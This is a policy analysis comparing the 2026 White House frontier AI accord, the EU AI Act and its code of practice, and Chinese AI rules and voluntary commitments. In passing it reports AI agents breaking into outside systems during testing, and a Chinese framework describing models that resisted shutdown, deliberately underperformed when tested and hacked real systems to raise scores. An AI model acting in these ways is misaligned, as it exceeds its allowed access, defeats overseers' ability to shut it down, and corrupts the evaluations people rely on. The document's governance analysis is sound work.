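When Biden's officials asked for promises, the dangers were largely predictions. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

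On 29 September Trump hosted technology executives for lunch at the White House. He then took questions with the executives standing behind him, and posted the agreement on his social media site as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document itself is headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. All these companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon, both among the original seven, did not sign the accord.

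The one-page text starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and then describes four layers of controls and audits.

First, companies should monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models (roughly, how far a model does what its developer intends) "during training and deployment". The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. This improves on the 2023 red-teaming promise, which applied to public releases, because a model can do damage before it is released. Companies should also make sure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Mascellino connects this clause to disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases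 of Claude models getting into outside systems during evaluations, and Meta and OpenAI had reported testing incidents of their own. The clause is also one of the few promises about a result, so a company would break it if its model got into a hospital's network, however many tests the company had run.

Each company should then empower an internal team to confirm that the controls are working and that someone fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should check the same things. A committee of independent directors should receive reports from the people who run the controls, the internal team and the outside reviewer, and make sure the company deals with what they find.

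Listed American companies have a similar arrangement for their accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, managers answer for internal controls, an outside firm audits the books, and independent directors supervise the auditor. But financial auditors must also publish an opinion, may not sell certain other services to the same client, face inspection by a public oversight board, and apply accounting standards that the client did not write. The AI accord has the same structure but none of these additional requirements.

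The most serious gap is probably the lack of outside standards. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose a developer sets its monitoring system to flag only attempts to break into government networks. If a model breaks into a hospital's network and the system doesn't flag it, the auditor can truthfully report that the system operated as intended. A good auditor would also criticize the design, but the accord doesn't require this.

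The accord's wording is also soft. In the text that Forbes and the Washington Examiner printed, companies "should implement" the four layers, and "should" normally expresses advice. The last sentence is firmer, because the signatories write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Together, these passages amount to a promise to do what the signatories think companies ought to do. Some news reports used stronger words than the accord did. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency ANI on webindia123, says that companies "must" act and that the document "mandates" the layers.

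The White House announced no mechanism for enforcing the accord, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who use the models for harm, but that threat would not apply to a developer that neglects its audits. The signatories also hope to give the public confidence in the technology, yet the audit reports go to the company's own directors and nobody has to publish them, so the audits do little to make outsiders more likely to notice a broken promise.

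The 2026 signatories say only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. They committed themselves whether or not a law ever requires the same steps, while the companies that made promises in 2023 had expected regulation to replace them. The 2026 commitments were made on a day when opponents blocked an AI bill in the Senate.

### The December deadlines

The accord had no deadlines. The companies later agreed some with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.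 It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The companies listed are the same as in September, except that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, replaces xAI.

These dates make the accord easier to check. In January anyone will be able to ask Meta or Nvidia for the name of its auditor and a copy of its roadmap. But a company can meet all the December dates by appointing people and publishing a plan, and Stan notes that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The auditors also arrive a month before the standards, which is awkward but could be useful if the companies let them help with the drafting. The standards are "internal", which suggests that each of the six companies will write its own, so the minimums could differ from company to company.

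### The two texts side by side

| | Commitments of 2023 | Accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Sixteen: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI; Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI; Apple | Six: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Subject | Testing, security, watermarks, public reports, research | Internal controls and the checking of them |
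| Models covered | For the specific promises, only models more powerful than a stated threshold | Frontier models, in training and in use |
| Precision | Detailed on red-teaming, model weights, watermarks and reports; vague on research and social benefit | Clear about who checks; says little about what counts as an adequate control |
| Verification | None beyond the companies' own public reports | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee, with no duty to publish findings |
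| Deadlines | None | None at signing; 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 added later |
| Duration | Until regulations cover substantially the same issues | Whether or not a law requires the same steps |
| Penalty | None | None |

The accord does not replace the earlier commitments, and a company that has signed both could use one to make up for the weaknesses of the other. Although neither text asks for it, Google, for instance, could have its auditor check that it has red-teamed its models for all five dangers listed in 2023. Someone independent would then be verifying a fairly precise promise.

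The accord's four layers also leave out watermarks, bias and public reports about what a model can do. For the five companies that signed both texts, any promise on those subjects still rests on the 2023 document, which xAI never signed.

### What defenders and critics made of them

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, had a more basic objection to the 2023 commitments than the critics who wanted laws to follow them. She told the Associated Press that closed-door talks with companies were not enough, and that a wider public debate would raise issues the companies would never commit to because those issues affect how they make money. The text partly supports her view, since the signatories promised nothing about, for example, what data they train on or how fast they would build more powerful models.

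The 2023 text had the advantage of detail, which let outsiders measure companies against it, as Wang and colleagues later did. Scoring companies against the 2026 accord in the same way would be difficult, because a researcher could record only whether a company has an auditor and a committee.

Supporters of the accord disagree about whether it is enough. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership, which Basu read as treating the matter as settled. Amodei, who has argued for slowing frontier development, signed but told reporters it was only "a start", and Zuckerberg also called it "a start". At the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation but warned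 that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

Trump argued for self-policing on the grounds that the models are very complex and that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". Sunak had made much the same observation in 2023, but as a reason for governments to examine models themselves. Trump's premise is also hard to reconcile with the accord he had just signed, which depends on outside auditors being able to examine the models. If they can, government inspectors could presumably learn to do it too.

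Several critics objected to the phrase "morally binding". A Newsweek commentary, summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), argued that AI cannot conceive of morality and that "morality" is perhaps the last word anyone associates with corporate boardrooms. The point about AI is mistaken, because the accord binds executives, not their models. The point about boardrooms is fairer, because the accord's highest authority is a board committee.

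Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, made a stronger case in comments that Duball quotes. He argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" between developers would reduce the risks, because the American people bear the consequences of the developers' unsafe decisions. A company that pays only part of the cost of an accident will tend to choose controls that are too weak, and an audit confirming that those controls work does not change that incentive. A defender of the audits could answer that they give directors written warnings, which would be awkward to have ignored if a lawsuit followed.

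Others think the whole voluntary approach falls short, even when they welcome a particular step. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), Anthony Aguirre called Trump's June order on early access to models "an important step in the right direction" but said that voluntary frameworks were not enough.

Microsoft, which is not part of the accord, now wants rules that go further. In *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), published in December, the company complains of a race "being run without rules". It wants the law to require government testing of the most advanced models before release and to limit the most dangerous capabilities. Such rules would burden the leading developers most, and several of them compete with Microsoft, so the company has some self-interest in proposing them. Still, the proposal makes it unlikely that Microsoft stayed out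 of the accord because it found the terms too strict.

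## What did the European Union do while its AI law was being written?

Between 2019 and 2025 the EU published voluntary ethical guidelines, collected voluntary pledges from companies and endorsed a voluntary code of practice. Much of the AI Act's content came from the guidelines, and following the code is now one way for companies to comply with the act. The pledges mattered least. Officials proposed them in 2023 as a stopgap for chatbots and the models behind them, but companies signed only after the act had become law, and the pledges contained little about those models.

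### From ethical guidelines to a bill

The European Commission appointed its expert group on AI in June 2018. The group published draft guidelines that December, which drew more than 500 comments, according to ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines*. The final Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, published on 8 April 2019, set out seven requirements for AI systems and included a list of questions that developers could use to assess their own products.

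The Commission then invited companies, research institutes and public authorities to try out the questions, starting that summer. More than 350 organisations took part, by the Commission's later count, and nobody had to publish their answers. The expert group issued a revised list in July 2020.

In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act and, in its explanatory notes, traced the main requirements to the guidelines. Most of these requirements applied only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan.

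| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | What became of it in the 2021 bill |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Duty for high-risk systems: a person must be able to oversee the system and stop it |
| Technical robustness and safety | Duty for high-risk systems: risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Duty for high-risk systems on the quality of training data; privacy left mostly to existing law |
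| Transparency | Duty for high-risk systems to keep logs and come with instructions; separate duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Partly a duty: developers of high-risk systems must check their data for bias, but accessibility and diverse teams stayed voluntary |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | Voluntary, through codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Duty for high-risk systems: documentation, quality management and checks before sale, with fines for breaches |

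Some of the guidelines' details also appeared in the bill. One question on the 2019 list was whether the system had a stop button or a safe way to abort an operation. The bill required high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar.

The guidelines influenced the law, but slowly. A 2026 amendment postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Companies will have to meet most of these requirements more than eight years after they could first read about them.

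### The gap in 2023 and two attempts to fill it

The 2021 bill classified AI systems by what people use them for. This works for a program that only reads X-rays but not for the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, because the same model can write a poem, screen job applicants or explain how a toxin works. Under the Commission's original text, a developer that sold such a model without intending a high-risk use would have had very few duties.

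The European Parliament's June 2023 version of the act added duties for developers of "foundation models", then the usual term for what the act now calls general-purpose AI models. Millions of Europeans were already using these models, but the duties could not take effect until the Parliament had agreed a text with the member states and companies had been given time to prepare.

Thierry Breton, the EU's commissioner for the internal market, met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in Brussels on 24 May 2023. Afterwards Breton proposed an AI Pact, under which developers would start following the coming law voluntarily. A week later Margrethe Vestager proposed a transatlantic code of conduct.

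No separate transatlantic code appeared. But Vestager had meant the draft for the G7, so the code of conduct that the G7 issued at the end of October can fairly be seen as its successor. The G7 code took five months, which was still much quicker than legislation.

The AI Pact began later than Breton had proposed and in a different form. Companies first signed its pledges on 25 September 2024, sixteen months after his proposal and eight weeks after the AI Act entered into force. The European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024) describes the signatories as a mix of multinationals and smaller European firms, from industries including banking, healthcare, cars and aircraft. More than 230 companies have now signed.

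The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the act, drafted the pledges and revised them after hearing from companies and others. The Commission lists three core actions for signatories: adopting a strategy for governing their use of AI and working towards compliance with the act, identifying which of their systems are likely to count as high-risk, and teaching their staff about AI. Over half the signatories made further promises, for example on human oversight or labelling deepfakes. The pledges are not legally binding, and the Commission asked signatories to report publicly on their progress after a year.

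Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, as did Airbus, Porsche and the owner of Booking.com. Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Mistral and Nvidia are not on the Commission's list. Meta said in 2024 that it was focusing on complying with the act itself and might join later.

These absences don't mean much. The three core pledges suit a company, such as a bank, that uses dozens of AI tools and doesn't know which ones the law will cover. OpenAI could keep all three without testing whether its models help people make weapons. Anthropic and Mistral, which stayed out of the pact, signed the much more demanding code of practice the following year.

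### The dispute of November 2023

By the autumn of 2023 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states were close to agreeing on duties for the most powerful foundation models. France, Germany and Italy then objected, and a meeting on 10 November broke up early. About a week later the three governments published a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of statutory duties for foundation models.

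Under their plan, developers would publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do, its limits and how its developer tested it. An EU body could help write guidelines and check the cards. There would be no penalties at first, though governments could add some later if developers kept violating the code. The lack of initial penalties made the plan closer to a pledge than to a law, despite the confusing phrase "mandatory self-regulation".

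The three governments gave two main reasons. They argued that the risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself", so the law should regulate a hiring tool, for example, but not the model underlying it. They also warned that imposing "un-tested norms" on a young technology could hold back European developers trying to catch up with American ones. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had both been lobbying. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral and owned shares in it. The lobbying helps explain why governments that had accepted the AI Act's general approach changed their minds so late, though it doesn't make their arguments wrong.

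The Parliament's negotiators replied that many problems can only be fixed in the model. Suppose a ten-person company builds a hiring tool on a model it rents from a large developer. If the model has learned to prefer men's CVs, the small company can't retrain it and may not be able to find out why. A law that regulated only applications would make the small company responsible for the large one's mistake. The negotiators also doubted that companies would follow an expensive code if there were no penalties for breaking it.

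The argument about applications is strongest for harms such as unfair lending, where a model causes no harm until somebody uses it to assess borrowers. It is much weaker for help with biological weapons, because an ordinary chatbot could provide that help without any high-risk application being involved. The hacking incidents of 2026 also count against the three governments' view, because those models were still in testing when they got into outside systems. A law that began with the finished application would have applied too late.

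Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. It gave the Parliament its statutory duties, in two tiers. Every developer of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy on copyright
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Developers that release a model openly and for free are exempt from the first two.

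The second tier covers models with "systemic risk". Their developers must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. There is no exemption for open models in this tier. The act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so it took

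6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations,

nearly four times the threshold. A developer can try to persuade the Commission that a model above the line is not that dangerous, and the Commission can add a model below it.

The three governments also got some of what they wanted. Most developers did not face the heavier duties, and the law kept codes as a way to comply. President Macron still complained that Europe was regulating things it had not yet invented, but France dropped its resistance in February 2024 and the member states approved the text unanimously.

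### How the code of practice connects to the law

The act's duties are short and general. A developer must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, for instance, but the act does not specify which tests to run or how many. The code of practice supplies the detail. The act required the AI Office to arrange its drafting, and the office appointed independent experts to chair the working groups. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired one of the groups on systemic risk. Deloitte's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that over 1,400 stakeholders were consulted and attributes a two-month delay to their disagreements.

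The experts finished the code in July 2025. The Commission and the member states then had to assess it, and on 1 August they judged it adequate for showing compliance. The act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply the next day.

The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and one on safety and security for models with systemic risk. Under the safety chapter, a company preparing a new model starts with a written framework that defines tiers of risk, usually by what a model can do. The framework also specifies which tiers are acceptable and what safeguards each requires. The company must consider at least four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

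The company then tests the model and compares the results with its risk tiers. Outside evaluators must take part unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report explaining its tests and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also protect the model's weights from theft, including by criminal groups and its own employees.

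Companies also report serious incidents after releasing a model. If the model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the company has two days to report it to the AI Office. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of the model's weights, and ten for a death.

Companies still write much of their own standard under this chapter, since they define the tiers. So a cautious developer could hold back a model that a less cautious one would release. But the AI Office reads the framework and can object to it, which makes it harder for a company to set a standard just to suit its latest model.

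In the economic model described earlier, a company signs a pledge to make a law less likely. Here the law had already passed, so the Commission had to offer other benefits. It promised to concentrate its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code, which makes the Commission's behaviour easier to predict. According to Bristows' *EU AI Act general purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office would also treat a signatory as acting in good faith for the first year, even if it had not carried out every commitment straight away. The act itself requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

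The Commission suggests that companies that decline to sign the code do a gap analysis, going through its measures and explaining what they do instead to meet the act's duties. It warns that these companies may get more questions and more requests for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about them. A signatory can opt out of one chapter, but it then loses the benefits for that chapter, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

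Meta refused to sign the code. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Although the code is voluntary, Kaplan had a point if the AI Office expects non-signatories to compare themselves with it measure by measure, because it then becomes a standard for them too.

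xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that other parts of the act and the code were harmful to innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. It therefore has to show in some other way that it complies on transparency and copyright. Twenty-five other companies had signed the whole code by the start of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Mistral's signature is notable, given its lobbying two years earlier.

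### What the AI Office has enforced

For the first year the duties were binding, but the AI Office had no power to enforce them. It held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which companies explained their practices and officials suggested improvements. The Office has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It has sole authority over the rules for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), so companies don't have to deal with 27 national regulators on them.

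According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, the AI Office can demand documents, get access to a model and commission an independent evaluation of it. It can then require a company to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can also be fined for giving inaccurate answers or refusing access to a model.

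Models released in the EU before 2 August 2025 are a large exception, because companies have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance. OpenAI can therefore keep an older model such as GPT-4o on sale for those two years without meeting the requirements that the act sets for new models.

The European Commission still prefers to talk first. Its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes the dialogues as the "first tool of choice" and says they may intensify. The formal powers are for cases where they fail.

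The AI Office first used those powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent requests for information. A spokesman told Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), citing a Euractiv report, says that the 30 or so requests were about copyright and that only selected developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security. These developers had to explain, among other things, how they stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, and what they do with outside evaluators' safety recommendations. The two accounts differ slightly but probably describe the same letters. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the AI Office, reports in *Takeaways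 for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers with systemic-risk models got additional questions.

OpenAI and Anthropic soon faced closer attention because of the summer's hacking incidents, including an OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for such companies to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

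Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Under a purely voluntary arrangement, officials could only have accepted what they were given or asked again. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they affected anyone in the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

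In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. It told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information", but people familiar with the matter expected formal proceedings in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The AI Office has announced no fine or recall under the rules for general-purpose models.

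It is unclear whether the AI Office has enough people to go further. In 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the advocacy group Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent scientists, which held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and others, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about things like computing power and test results.

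There is also a legal obstacle, because the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and the incidents happened during tests. Lawyers told Euronews that this may put them outside the AI Office's powers. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested getting around this by treating the incidents as evidence that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. The act gives this theory some support, because it requires developers of systemic-risk models to deal with risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. But a model still in testing may not yet count as one the act covers. If the Commission opens proceedings, it will have to defend its reading of these two provisions, and the EU's courts may end up deciding between them.

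## How did China combine voluntary norms with early binding rules?

China's early binding rules on AI mostly govern what AI products show to the Chinese public. For the dangers that worried Western governments in 2023, such as help with weapons or loss of control, Chinese officials have relied on guidance, technical standards and a pledge that 17 companies signed in December 2024. A common objection is that none of this is really voluntary, because the state has so many ways to pressure companies. The evidence supports that objection much more strongly for political content than for frontier risks.

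### Principles and norms before the rules

On 17 June 2019, an expert committee set up by the Ministry of Science and Technology issued eight governance principles for "responsible AI". Most of the advice, such as being fair and protecting privacy, would have fitted into the EU's guidelines. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), the fifth principle is that AI should be "secure/safe and controllable", and the last includes continued research on the risks of "increasingly advanced AI". The principles also include self-discipline, but they don't make anyone responsible for checking it.

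The same committee issued a set of ethical norms on 25 September 2021. The set contains six basic norms and more specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI, according to China Justice Observer's *China Issues Code of Ethics for New-Generation AI* (2021). One basic norm is that people should be able to stop dealing with an AI system, or shut it down, at any time. The norms do not specify how anyone would enforce them, as the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *ITOW* points out.

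The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance was founded in 2017 under the guidance of several government bodies. In 2019 it published a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline, which offered companies basic principles and practical guidance for developing and using AI. New America's *Translation* noted that it was unclear whether all the alliance's members would sign a final version. In 2024 the alliance produced a pledge that companies signed.

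### Binding rules for public services

Meanwhile, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, was writing binding rules with other agencies. The first set took effect on 1 March 2022 and covers recommendation algorithms, the software that selects the videos, articles or goods a user sees next. Companies must let users turn off personalised recommendations. Delivery platforms must protect couriers' rights when an algorithm assigns their orders and calculates their pay.

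Companies whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people must also file details of the algorithm with the CAC within ten working days of launch, including its type and the company's own security assessment. They must also carry out a security assessment under state rules. The fine for a breach is only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, a very small sum for a company the size of ByteDance, but regulators can also order a service to stop updating its content.

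Rules on synthetic media followed on 10 January 2023. Companies whose software generates or alters images, audio, video or text must label results that could mislead the public and tell customers to get consent from anyone whose face or voice they edit. Chinese companies were therefore legally required to label deepfakes six months before American companies promised to develop watermarks. More detailed labelling rules took effect in September 2025.

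The rules on generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023, came out of a short but substantive negotiation. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) says the government "significantly" revised its draft. The April draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which no developer of a large language model could honestly promise. The final version asks them to take effective measures to improve the data's accuracy. It also exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

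A public chatbot that could influence opinion needs a security assessment and a filing. In practice, this requirement works more like a licence than a notification. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August, after officials had cleared it. By the end of 2024, the CAC had registered 302 generative AI services.

The standards committee TC260 published the details of the test in February 2024. A company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. If it has people check 1,000 of the model's answers, at least 900 must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 285 of 300 questions that it should refuse, and it may refuse no more than 15 of 300 that it should answer. The limit on refusals stops companies from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything.

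TC260's document was technically only guidance, and the national standard that succeeded it in November 2025 is a "recommended" one. But a company that ignores the test will struggle to get its chatbot registered, so the standard has much of the effect of a rule.

### How far the rules reach severe risks

The 31 risks start with content that incites people to subvert state power, and include discrimination and breaches of privacy but not loss of control. In its 2024 document, TC260 does ask companies to watch for models that can deceive people or copy themselves, and for models that could help make biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no test or passing score for any of these.

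The rules on generative AI apply to some weapons risks. If a public chatbot gives a user instructions for making a nerve agent, those instructions are illegal content and the developer must deal with them. The rules do not apply when an unreleased model breaks out of a laboratory's test environment, because the developer hasn't offered the model to the public.

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of what the Chinese state means by AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". For example, a model can fail the test for discussing politics too freely. Developers may also spend effort on political filtering that they could have spent on other dangers, although some methods, such as training a model to refuse, serve both purposes.

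China still has no general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced in 2023 that it would work towards one, and academics have since written drafts. Legislators have instead added AI to existing statutes. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 mentions AI but gives developers no new duties, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. (Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.)

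### Guidance on frontier risks

In July 2024, a major meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* found that the main results that year were guidance and voluntary standards. The most important was TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), published on 9 September, which covered misuse for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as well as the possibility of AI one day escaping human control.

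The second version, published in September 2025, added five grades of risk, from low to "extremely serious". SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the grade depends on where and how widely people use a system, and on how intelligent it is. An agent that helps run a power grid would therefore get a higher risk grade than a chatbot that recommends films, even if both use the same model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the framework "is not a binding regulatory document", but it was written under the CAC's guidance and could preview future standards or regulations.

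The third version came out on 14 September 2026, shortly after the American hacking incidents. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that refused to shut down, models that deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. It warns that AI may improve itself faster than people can foresee or control. It also says that users can remove the safeguards from an open model, and that the developer cannot then repair every copy. This is a serious admission because China's leading companies publish their models' weights.

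The same document makes promoting innovation the "first priority" and lists other countries' export controls as a safety risk. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an official involved in the work described a system of company self-assessment, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. That would improve on self-assessment alone, but the framework itself sets no penalty for companies that decline to take part.

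In July 2025, Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published the voluntary *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the closest Chinese equivalent to a Western company's safety framework. Developers who follow it set "yellow lines", which give early warning of a dangerous ability, and "red lines", which a model must not cross. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment. The laboratory tested a range of recent models that summer and found that none had crossed a red line, but most had crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people.

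### The commitments of December 2024

Seventeen companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, announced the commitments. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu (now also called Z.ai), MiniMax, DeepSeek and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, did not sign.

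In an earlier article, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw a "surprising consensus" between these promises and the ones that mostly Western companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Zhipu also signed the Seoul text. The table compares the six clauses of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) with the closest promises in the Seoul text and the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023).

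| Chinese commitment | Closest promise by Western companies | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Appoint a leader for AI safety, set up specialised teams and define "realistic safety risk baselines" | 2023: empower safety teams, in general terms<br>2024: define risks too severe to accept and publish a safety framework | Chinese text is firmer on staffing but doesn't require companies to publish their baselines |
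| 2. Have red teams test models before each release or update | 2023: internal and external red-teaming, with attention to five dangers | Chinese text covers updates and has no capability threshold, but omits outside testers and weapons |
| 3. Protect training data from tampering, encrypt operational data and control access to it | 2023: advance privacy, in general terms | Chinese text is much more specific |
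| 4. Monitor infrastructure, test it for weaknesses and plan for incidents | 2023: protect unreleased model weights, including from insiders | Chinese text covers more equipment but does not mention weights |
| 5. Disclose safety measures and a model's abilities, limits and risks | 2023: publish a report on each significant release in scope, including adversarial test results | Chinese companies need not publish test results |
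| 6. Research the risks of agents and robots, share the findings and help with pressing social problems | 2023: research risks to society and help with its greatest challenges | Very similar |

Carnegie's comparison is fair for methods, since both sides promised red-teaming and more openness, but weaker for the dangers they address. The Chinese clause on testing gives priority to a model's reasoning and its performance in fields such as education, healthcare and law. A company could follow it carefully without testing whether its model helps people make a virus more infectious. The sixth clause does mention "uncontrollable elements" in agents, but as a subject for research.

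The other large difference is that the Chinese text has no promise to give up a model that is too dangerous, although a company could write one into its own baselines. The companies in Seoul agreed that in extreme cases they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as UKTN (2024) reported. Chinese companies also made no promise to pay outsiders for finding weaknesses. They did not need to promise to label AI-generated content, because the law already required it.

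### Regulators and companies in 2026

Chinese regulators paid more attention to frontier risks in 2026 but still relied mainly on tests and advice. In February, a state-backed safety benchmark expanded to cover loss of control, deception and dangerous misuse, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reported that CAICT had invited companies to register for its safety assessments. Chen (2026) described another state-led benchmark in July in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*.

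Some of the advice was addressed directly to the public. In March the Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" about OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. Discussion of it on the social network Xiaohongshu passed a million views. The manual was a warning to users and placed no duty on OpenClaw's developers.

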